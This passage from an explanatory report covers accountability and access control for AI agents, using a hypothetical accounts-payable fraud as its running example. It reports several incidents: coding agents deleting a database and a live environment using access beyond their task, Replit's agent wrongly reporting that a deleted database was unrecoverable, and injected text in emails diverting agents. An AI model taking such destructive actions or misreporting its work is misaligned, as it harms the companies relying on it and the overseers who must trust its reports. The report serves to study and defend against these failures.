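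PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF quotes its founder as saying the company had no idea that the token also allowed deletions. Railway, the hosting company, largely agrees. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) that the token covered the whole account, that narrower types existed and that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's interface handled the agent's request like one from an ordinary deployment script and deleted the volume at once. A person who deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data.

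Agents can also inherit rights from the people who run them. In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking cloud costs failed in one region. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had reportedly taken on its operator's elevated permissions. Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the outage to a misconfigured role. It says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In both accounts, overly broad access led to the outage, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

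Permissions often outlast the reason for granting them. The accounts-payable agent was allowed to edit supplier records for a project to correct old addresses. Nobody withdrew the permission when the project ended, so the agent still had it when the false email arrived months later. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay. An expiry date on the token only partly solves the problem, because a task can finish before the token expires, and a permission that made sense at the first step of a long task may not make sense at the fiftieth.

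Text from outsiders can also misdirect an agent. An agent reads both its instructions and its working material as text and can mistake one for the other, so a message or document may lead it to do something its user never requested. Computer scientists call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. When a stranger's email prompts a payment request, the agent's credential is still valid, so the payment system cannot distinguish the request from one the user wanted.

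### The example under tighter controls

The AI RMF does not prescribe a remedy. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) criticises the framework for lacking practical measures of whether an agent uses tools safely. The paper describes a "static guardrail problem", in which an organisation certifies a system as responsible and then assumes it will keep behaving well. Its alternative includes least privilege and rules that software checks while the agent works.

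A company can apply least privilege by issuing credentials for one task at a time. The agent keeps a basic identity that only lets it request access. When an employee or a scheduler assigns a task, a separate service determines which actions and records the task needs, issues a token for only those, and cancels it when the task ends. For the morning's invoices, the accounts-payable agent would receive a token to read email and pay suppliers using the bank details already on file. If the agent tried to change the account number, the supplier database would reject the change, and the company would lose no money to the thief.

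This works less well if the task is to process suppliers' change requests, because the token must then allow the edit. The false account number would stay in the record after the token expired, and the next payment run, using its own valid token, would send the thief $380,000.

Runtime authorisation would catch that by deciding whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, based on the task and context. Software outside the model intercepts each request, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. *Progent* (2025) describes such a system, whose rules cover both the tool and the details of the request, such as an amount or a recipient. A suitable rule for the accounts-payable agent would hold all 40 payments, and any other payment to a bank account changed in the past 30 days, until an employee had telephoned the supplier on a number already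 on file.

The company also has to choose where to put the check. Surapani and colleagues explain that software close to the model has access to the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the payment system is harder to bypass but may have access only to the identity of the credential holder. A payment system that receives only an amount and an account number cannot apply the 30-day rule, because it does not receive the date the number changed. They therefore recommend checks at several points.

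Spending limits are simpler because they require no judgement about purpose. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, with a new single-use credential for each payment. Suppose the accounts-payable agent kept its $10,000 limit but could pay any one supplier no more than $25,000 a month. The loss would fall by 95%, because the first two payments would go through for a total of $19,000, but the system would refuse the third, which would bring the total to $28,500.

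The same cap would also block honest payments to a supplier that is owed $380,000. If the company raised the cap to fit its normal business, the fraud would fit under it too. A rate limit would slow the fraud but not block it. At five payments a day, the agent would need eight days to send all 40, which gives the supplier or an employee time to notice.

Reversible actions also give people time to intervene. A bank transfer is hard to recover once it has settled, so the company would have to hold the money first. It might delay payments to a new account for 48 hours and notify the supplier's previous contact. If the real supplier objected in time, the company would cancel the payments and restore the old details, but if nobody read the notice, the thief would still receive all the money after the delay. Railway adopted the same delay for deletions after the PocketOS incident. It suits data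 better than money because a deleted volume can sit untouched until the period ends.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of task-limited tokens. The study gave five small models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. After a model chose its next action, the test submitted the same request with a broad token and with task-limited tokens. This separates the effect of the permissions from the model's randomness.

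With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited tokens, none did. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and the limited tokens blocked all of them without refusing any request that the task allowed. The models were far weaker than commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current product would take harmful actions, but the refusals do not depend on the model's quality. A more serious limitation is that Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions for each task by hand, which a company with thousands of different tasks could not do.

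Noyan tested whether software could do that job, using 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, weighted by how dangerous they were. Compared with giving an agent all 15, limiting it to its department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lost at least one permission they required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should keep this below 10%, and no setting did. *PRISM*, which learns roles from records of past tasks, cut the harm within an agent's reach from 100% to 15.9%, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

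When Noyan removed the predictive model and banned dangerous combinations of rights across whole departments, these cruder controls blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two rights in a banned combination. Checking only when an agent tries to use the second right should let those tasks through, but Noyan did not test this. The bans removed no rights in Finance, where an accounts-payable agent would work, because the fictional company's policy let that department both read the database and email outsiders.

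*SPA* (2026) tested rules that stop untrusted text from supplying the details of sensitive actions. It used AgentDojo, a public set of office, travel and banking tasks that contain hidden text meant to divert the agent. Only four attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded in 949 runs with them, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%. That is a large drop for so small a reduction in attacks. It is easy to understand in accounts payable, where the agent can't do its job without taking amounts from suppliers' invoices.

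Rules on individual requests did better in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which compared *Progent* with another policy system. Neither system let an attack through, and agents under attack still completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87% to 89% of office tasks. The trade-off between security and task completion therefore depends heavily on the work, and companies should measure it on their own tasks before relying on a published figure.

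Training a model to use only the authority its task needs is a useful supplement to permission checks. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, reduced the cases in which a small model exceeded that authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, but they say such training does not replace the checks. Using a more capable model does not replace them either. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully designed attacks on four larger models succeeded on average 79% or 91% of the time, depending on how the agent planned its work, and the more capable models tended to do worse. Those models are no longer the newest, but the result supports the respondents who told NIST that companies cannot rely on a model to refuse.

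Companies can also overestimate their controls because their tests are weak. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) tested four automated attack services on ten real applications, including a banking assistant. Each service succeeded in only 21% to 25% of its attempts, and together they broke the security policy in 18 of 46 scenarios. A company that gets a clean report from one service may therefore still have a weakness that the service missed.

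### Permitted actions that are still wrong

All these controls need someone to turn an intention into a rule. A clerk told to "pay our suppliers what we owe them" understands that this excludes paying a thief, but software needs a list of permitted actions, recipients, amounts and dates. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted way to express the purpose of a task so that the system receiving a request can enforce it. The large cloud companies' access tools can restrict which types of action an agent takes, but they do not record which user's task justifies a particular action.

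A model can translate the instruction into permissions, as in Noyan's system, but it can also be deceived. Noyan acknowledges that the predictive model will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description. People also make mistakes when they write rules. The 30-day rule works only because somebody foresaw fraud involving bank details, and a thief who knew about the rule could wait until the 30 days had passed.

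Even a perfect rule allows bad decisions. The accounts-payable agent might pay a genuine supplier twice, accept an inflated price or settle an invoice for goods that never arrived. Each payment would go to an approved recipient for less than $10,000. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested how well software could spot such problems in simulated agent payments. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which developed the detector they used, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

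Srivastava and Paul's detector caught 90% of payments over an agent's limit and 53% of cases in which an agent split a payment to stay under it. It flagged only 6% of payments to a substituted recipient, about the same as its 6.5% rate of false alarms on honest activity. It caught 3% of overcharges, because honest prices also vary. It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of fraud. The figures for each type are rough because they rest on only about 30 examples, but the detector was clearly much better at enforcing a payment limit than at telling whether a payment was right.

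The simulation was modelled on automated purchases with a median value of $0.007. One human review would cost 143 times as much as that payment, so checking each purchase by hand would make no financial sense. For a $9,500 invoice, the same review would cost about a hundredth of 1% of the payment, and even a long telephone call to the supplier would be cheap.

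## Tracing an agent's action to the person who authorised it

When an agent makes a wrong payment that its permissions allowed, somebody has to work out how it happened. In the accounts-payable example, the company learns that $380,000 went to a thief only when the real supplier asks for its money. The bank's records contain the amounts, the dates and the thief's account number, but they don't show how that number got into the supplier's file or who allowed an agent to put it there.

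An investigator needs to know which agent acted, on whose authority and under what instruction. The investigator also needs to know which model version and tools the agent was using, and who could have stopped it. The answers can lead to different people. Suppose an agent made a series of improper payments. If the vendor replaced the model the night before, the vendor has to explain the change. If the agent had a tool for editing bank details, the manager who approved the tool has to explain that decision. If an employee received an alert at 9:05 and the last payment left at 11:00, the company has to explain why the payments continued for almost two hours.

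The evidence also has to persuade people who do not trust the company. It has to be strong enough that whoever authorised an action cannot credibly deny it later, a property security specialists call non-repudiation.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it a person's username and password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as common with both personal and company accounts. It amounts to impersonation, because the system receiving a request cannot tell the agent from the person.

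Suppose the accounts-payable agent uses the login of Dana, who runs the department. The supplier database will record that Dana changed the bank details at 9:02. That log cannot clear her if she is honest, or disprove her story if she was working with the thief and blames the agent. The same problem arises when an employee runs an agent on her own computer under her local account. NIST notes that many developers find this arrangement convenient.

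Running an agent on a service account, which a company creates for programs, avoids blaming an employee for the agent's actions but can leave nobody to question about them. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that is short of time and puts a procurement agent on an existing service account. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. A similar problem arises if a payroll program and two agents share an account called "finance-service", because its log shows only that one of the three acted.

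A separate account for each agent is less useful for tracing actions if the agent uses a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A log entry then proves only that somebody had the token. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, deleted the company's database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key, so a copied token does not work by itself.

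### Delegation

The alternative to impersonation is delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and its credential also names the person it is acting for. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. But one agent may act for many users, so a useful log entry needs to name both the agent and the user, as in "invoice agent 12, acting for Dana".

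Companies can already issue such credentials with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. It lets a person give a program limited access without revealing a password. A 2020 extension called token exchange adds separate fields for the person and the program acting for them. If that program passes the work to another, the new token can list both programs. However, under the extension, the receiving system must ignore earlier programs when deciding whether to grant access. A payment service could therefore accept a request that came through an agent it would have refused to deal with directly, although the token would preserve the history for an investigator.

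Authority should also shrink at each handoff. Dana may approve payments of up to $50,000. She might authorise an invoice agent to pay one supplier up to $10,000 that day, and the invoice agent might authorise a second agent to make a single payment of $9,500 within ten minutes. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the rule is

second agent's authority ⊆ invoice agent's authority ⊆ Dana's authority

If the second agent requests $12,000, the payment service can reject the request because it exceeds the amount the invoice agent had authority to delegate. To do so, the service needs reliable evidence of the earlier grants, and the second agent's own description of them is not sufficient.

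The trail is also unreliable if its starting point is wrong. Pindrop (2026), a security company that commented on NIST's plans, argues that everything later in the chain depends on proof that a human really gave the authorisation. Pindrop has a commercial interest in such checks, but its argument is sound. If a thief has logged in as Dana, even flawless records of every later step will lead to the wrong person.

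### One payment from request to bank

Suppose the company divides the work between two agents. The invoice agent reads suppliers' emails and maintains their records, and the payment agent sends money through an outside payment service. Dana asks the invoice agent to pay a $9,500 invoice.

| Link | What to record |
|---|---|
| Dana to the invoice agent | Dana's identity and how she logged in; her exact instruction; the time; the supplier, amount and expiry date she authorised |
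| The invoice agent's own work | The agent's identity and owner; the model version, standing instructions and available tools; each document it read; each tool it used and the result |
| Invoice agent to payment agent | Both agents' identities; the task and the narrower authority passed on; a reference to Dana's request |
| Payment agent to payment service | The payment agent's model version and tools; a credential naming Dana and the agent; the amount and account number; the rule or person that approved the payment |
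| Payment service to bank | The request as it arrived; the decision; the transaction number; the deadline for cancelling and who could cancel |

Every record needs the same request number, because the five links involve at least three organisations' systems, whose clocks may not match. Each organisation also has to protect its records from later editing, including by its own agents, because an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete the log stored beside it.

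With these records, the investigator can work backwards from the bank transfer. The payment agent took the account number from the supplier's file. The invoice agent had changed that number at 9:02, one minute after reading an email that claimed to come from the supplier. Dana's instruction did not mention bank details, so she authorised the payment but not the change. The next person to question is the manager who gave the invoice agent permission to edit supplier records. Without the record of the invoice agent's work, the investigator would see a valid instruction from Dana followed by a payment to a thief, and Dana would look responsible.

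Human approvals need the same care. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex to keep work moving. The entry "Dana approved" is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better record would include what her screen displayed, including any warning that the account number was new. An agent may also use a request for human input to obtain a person's password. It could then impersonate that person, which delegation is supposed to prevent.

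### NIST's concept paper and posts

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on these questions at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project would link users' identities to the agents that act for them, and each action to the agent that took it. It would also track where prompts and data came from, which would have led the investigator to the false email.

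The concept paper consists mostly of questions. One is whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with the task. A fixed identity makes it easy to find everything an agent did over a year. An identity that lasts for one task is less useful to a thief, but the company then needs a register linking thousands of expired identities to the agent that used them. Booth and colleagues also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action.

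Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST used public comments on the paper to write the August post, which argues that most problems with agents' identities are old and that companies are repeating mistakes security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system operating it. It also recommends that those credentials be short-lived and narrow in scope, and that companies not rely too heavily on human approval. In October, Booth and three colleagues followed it with the post on design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities.

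Existing standards cover much of this. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, can give each agent a cryptographic identity that other systems can check. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, conveys who has logged in. Rich Authorization Requests, another addition to OAuth, allow permissions more specific than a general right to make payments. The invoice agent, for example, could be authorised to pay a named supplier a specified amount.

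Other parts of this work are unfinished. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, but NIST says the specification for doing this is still being developed. Work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to the consumer is at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. The concept paper envisages a later practice guide, with example systems built in NCCoE's laboratories.

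### Longer chains and other companies' agents

Some specialists think NIST is building on the wrong protocols. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, Sharif argues that OAuth and related protocols assume a person who logs in and then supervises what follows, but agents do neither. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the established protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents and proposes a framework based on decentralised authentication, in which no single authority has to vouch for every agent.

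*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper edited by South (2025), finds that today's frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios and treats delegated authority as one of the harder long-term questions. WorkOS, which sells identity software, similarly says that delegation from a person to one agent works now, but that problems start when that agent launches a second one that calls a third. If Dana's company ran only the invoice agent, it could use existing standards to identify both her and the agent in every request.

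The critics' case is stronger when a chain crosses company boundaries. The payment service has to rely on an identity that Dana's company issued, and it may have no way to check how carefully the company issued it. Large organisations face this problem internally too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Doug Cossa as saying that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which is responsible for OpenID Connect, told NIST that people and agents rely on identity systems for detailed information that those systems are not yet mature enough to provide.

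The concept paper limits NIST's first project to agents inside an organisation and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which leaves the hardest tracing problem for later. If a customer sent her own shopping agent to claim a refund, the shop could not use the project's results to establish whose agent it was. The August post acknowledges that a business may struggle even to tell such an agent from a human if the customer has shared her password with it.

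A company can test its own trail without waiting for new standards or for someone to lose money. It could pick 20 completed payments at random and ask an employee who does not run the agents to trace each one to a person and an instruction, using only the records. If she can trace 17, the other three (15%) have no usable trail. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but each failure would help the company identify a specific missing record.

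### Causes, stated reasons and replays

One question in the concept paper is how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a way that is tamper-proof and verifiable. Actions are easier to verify because another system can confirm them. The supplier database, for example, would show whether the account number changed. An agent's statement of its intent is more text from the model, and it may not describe what produced the action. Tamper-proof storage would prove that the model wrote the statement, but not that it was true. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly reported that nobody could restore the database it had deleted.

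Even an accurate statement might be of little use. The deceived invoice agent would probably record that it was updating a supplier's details at the supplier's request. That matches the task as the false email presented it, so it would not help the company recognise the fraud.

The investigator could get better evidence by replaying the event in an isolated copy of the company's systems, running the agent 50 times with the false email in the inbox and 50 times without it. If the agent changed the account number in 45 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email was almost certainly the cause. For this test, the records need to include the exact model version, the standing instructions and everything the agent read. If the vendor has since withdrawn that version, the company can run the test only on a different model, which may behave differently.

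### Privacy, cost and access to the records

Records detailed enough for a replay contain a lot of private information. The refund agent's log would include customers' complaints, addresses and bank details, many of them belonging to people whose refunds had no problems. NIST also notes that companies often leave access keys unprotected in logs, so someone who got hold of the log could use the keys to steal.

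As a precaution, a company can keep the full text in a restricted store and put only a digital fingerprint of it in the main log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the text. But nobody can reconstruct the text from the code, so if the company deletes the originals after six months to protect customers' privacy, it will have nothing to replay if a customer complains later.

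Storage is a smaller worry than it first appears, at least for text. An agent that makes 20,000 refunds a month in six steps each produces 120,000 records. At 40 kilobytes each, or several thousand words, they would take up

120,000 × 40 kilobytes = 4.8 gigabytes

which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading them is what costs money. At one minute per record, a month's log would take 2,000 hours, the work of about 12 full-time employees. The company therefore needs software to select the records that people should read, and that software may miss the important ones.

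The injured person may not see any of these records. If an agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger, the shop has the agent's log, the vendor may hold the record of which model version was running, and the payment service has the transaction. The customer has only an email saying the refund went through. The logging that Booth and colleagues propose would make activity visible within a given system, platform or network, which mainly benefits its operator.

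Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But they are voluntary, so the customer cannot use them to demand the shop's log. A court could order the shop to disclose it, but she might have to sue before seeing the evidence of which firm was at fault, and few people would do that over £40.

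The shop could spare her some of that trouble by sending a receipt with every refund. The receipt would list the request number, the last digits of the account that received the money, the agent that handled the claim and the employee or department responsible for it. She could then spot the wrong account herself and know whom to ask, without seeing anyone else's data.

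## What deploying organisations and vendors each have to supply

To send its customer that receipt, the shop needs a request number from the vendor's software, an account number from the payment service and an employee who has agreed to deal with complaints. The shop has to appoint the employee itself, but it depends on the vendor for request numbers because it does not control the software. Much of accountability depends on both companies in this way, because the deployer knows the task, the data and the people affected, while the vendor controls the model, the default settings, the logging tools and the updates.

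| What is needed | From the deployer | From the vendor | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A manager who answers for the agent and can suspend it | | Deployer |
| Inventory | A list of every agent, its owner and its access | | Deployer |
| Safe defaults | | Narrow permissions and approval steps, switched on at installation | Vendor |
| Limits on authority | Permitted actions, amounts and recipients | Settings that enforce them | **Neither alone** |
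| Testing | Realistic cases from its own work | Test results and known failures | **Neither alone** |
| Human approval | Trained reviewers with enough time | A screen that shows the action and its risks | **Neither alone** |
| Records | Instructions, approvals and source documents | Model version and tool use | **Neither alone** |
| Model changes | New tests before the change takes effect | Advance notice and temporary access to the old version | **Neither alone** |
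| Shutdown | A person on call and a manual fallback | A switch for each agent | **Neither alone** |
| Compensation | Payment to the injured customer | A share of the cost, if the contract provides for it | Deployer |

HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, shows why so many rows need both parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, describes an agent built with Breeze as a joint product. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use it, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Often more than two parties are involved, and a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives cloud platforms and open-source projects a share of the responsibility.

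### Owners, inventories and risk tiers

An agent's owner needs specific duties as well as a title. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies deploying agents, describes how PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The business owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A risk team advises on access and controls, and employees check the drafts before using them. The development team monitors the system and manages model changes, so PwC would know which team should have noticed if a model update made the drafts worse.

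An inventory of agents is more reliable if an agent cannot work without being listed in it. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agents' identities, and that each identity be linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. An employee who set up an unregistered agent could then give it company credentials only by lending it her own.

Risk tiers help a company decide which agents need the most attention. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes that an assessor score each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, so that low scores elsewhere cannot hide a serious risk. The table compares the paper's scores for a typical transaction agent with scores for the accounts-payable agent that paid $380,000 to a thief.

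| Dimension | Typical transaction agent | Accounts-payable agent | Reason for the accounts-payable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | Nobody watches payments under $10,000 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | It handles one invoice at a time |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | A changed record affects later payments |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | It releases payments |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | It reaches an outside bank |
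| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | An error can affect the whole department |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | It keeps information during a session |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | Settled transfers are hard to recover |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | It has none |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Bank details are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | It does not combine data across sessions |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | It writes to two systems |
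| **Total** | **15** | **25** | |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** | |

Liu and colleagues' score of 1 for the typical agent's action authority is hard to defend. They define transaction agents as able to execute financial actions, but in their rubric a 1 is for agents that only read or advise, and a 3 is for full authority to execute transactions. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Another assessor might give the accounts-payable agent a 2 for reversibility, since banks recover some transfers, but its three other scores of 3 would keep it in Tier 3.

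Liu and colleagues suggest basic controls for Tier 1, such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds a shutdown switch and closer monitoring, and Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval. Four of their seven example agents fall into Tier 3 and none into Tier 1, so a company with dozens of agents may find that most of them need Tier 3 controls, which are the most expensive. It could use the agents' total scores to decide which to deal with first.

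Dayos, a company that automates office work, applies tiers to types of action instead of whole agents. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, its IT agent handles 60% of support tickets by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This makes better use of staff time than applying one tier to the whole agent, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly. Dayos puts password resets in the automated group because they are reversible. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, a second reset would lock the impostor out but would not recover anything they had already taken.

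### Human approval and its limits

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and refers 5% of them to a person, who spends two minutes on each:

2,000 × 0.05 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes

One employee can do this in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing every action would take 4,000 minutes a day, which is more than eight full working days. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

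A reviewer can compare an invoice with an order in two minutes, but cannot phone a supplier about new bank details in that time. If each of the 100 referrals needed a 15-minute call, the calls would take 25 hours of staff time a day. A company therefore has to decide what a proper check involves before it decides how many actions to refer.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own limits. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments. An agent that only makes payments would need approval for every one, so the company would have to set a threshold by amount or recipient.

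An error can get through because the rules don't refer it to the reviewer or because she misses it. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 actions are wrong, the rules refer 12 of those to the reviewer, and she catches nine. The other 11 go through, and eight of them would do so even if she caught every error referred to her.

Research on AI-assisted programming gives some reason to doubt that she would catch nine. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study by Perry and others in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but believed it was more secure. Those programmers were not reviewing a queue of approval requests, so the study does not provide an error rate for reviewers, but it does show that people can be overconfident in AI-assisted work. IMDA warns of the same tendency, called automation bias, and expects it to grow as agents become more reliable, because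 a reviewer who has seen 500 correct requests has little reason to check the next one closely.

IMDA suggests checking whether oversight is working by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who clears 100 requests in 20 minutes is probably not reading them. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because someone who rejects one request in 100 may be inattentive or may be supervising a reliable agent.

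The company could distinguish the two by planting 20 false requests in the queue over a month and blocking them from taking effect if approved. If the reviewer approved six, she would be missing about 30% of errors of that kind. The company could then give her fewer requests or better information and repeat the test.

Vendors affect how well human approval works because they design the approval screen. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language before asking for approval. Companies that deploy agents can also reduce the number of approval requests. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lets its programmers run coding agents in an isolated environment, where some commands need no approval because they can do little damage.

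### Stopping an agent and working without it

When reviewers miss an error, the company needs a quick way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index, but none for four that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who had to halt a shop's delivery and booking agents to stop a faulty refund agent would have a reason to hesitate.

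Some stops should be automatic. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when the human approver is unreachable, and setting alert thresholds in advance. The accounts-payable company could suspend its agent automatically after a third payment in an hour to the same recently changed account. With payments of $9,500 each, this rule would limit the loss to $28,500 if it worked as intended.

The work has to continue after a shutdown. If the agent did 2,000 tasks a day and each takes six minutes by hand, employees will need 200 hours to do a day's tasks, or 25 people working an eight-hour day. Few companies keep that many in reserve, so the plan should specify which tasks come first. IMDA adds that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over. An annual drill in which staff process a morning's invoices without the agent would reveal this before an emergency.

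The incident plan should also specify how quickly the vendor must preserve its logs and whom to call there at night. A contact who answers only during office hours in another time zone is little help while payments are still leaving the account.

### Responsibility within a team of agents

Companies that divide work among several agents may end up with no agent checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The requirements were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the agents could not meet both requirements.

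In each team, a project-manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a company cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on other work.

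Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams less often tested the finished software on real data and less often discovered that it would harm patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker for the news recommender.

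In one setup, the project manager made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, or 32 points if the project manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

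Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost, so their results are weak evidence of how often teams fail when both goals are achievable. The remedy also conflicts with least privilege, because an agent that can change any file can do a great deal of damage if someone deceives it. In accounts payable, a safer version, which they did not test, might let the lead agent inspect the whole chain and hold a payment, but not edit records or send money. A manager would still have to answer for that agent, since an agent cannot face the consequences that accountability requires.

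### What vendors disclose

Safe defaults are among the most useful things a vendor can provide, because a small company may never change the settings it receives. CodeBuddy can read files without permission, but by default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. HubSpot's Breeze also requires approval by default, although a customer can set up agents that start automatically and act without it. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer protective features as optional extras, which leaves more to the buyer.

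Buyers also need to know how the vendor tested its product and where it failed. The index, which covers the position at the end of 2025, contains little of this:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders, and only three had documented outside tests.
- Four had a safety report on the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model.
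- Nine had no documented safeguards against harmful actions.
- Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit.

Of the 240 entries covering eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents, 135 were blank. Business platforms had the highest share of blank entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. This matters because business platforms are the products most likely to handle a company's refunds or invoices.

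These counts cover only public information. A vendor may have run tests it never published, or may show the results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but only four of the 30 had provided substantive comments. Publishing a detailed list of weaknesses can help an attacker, but vendors can share it privately with buyers.

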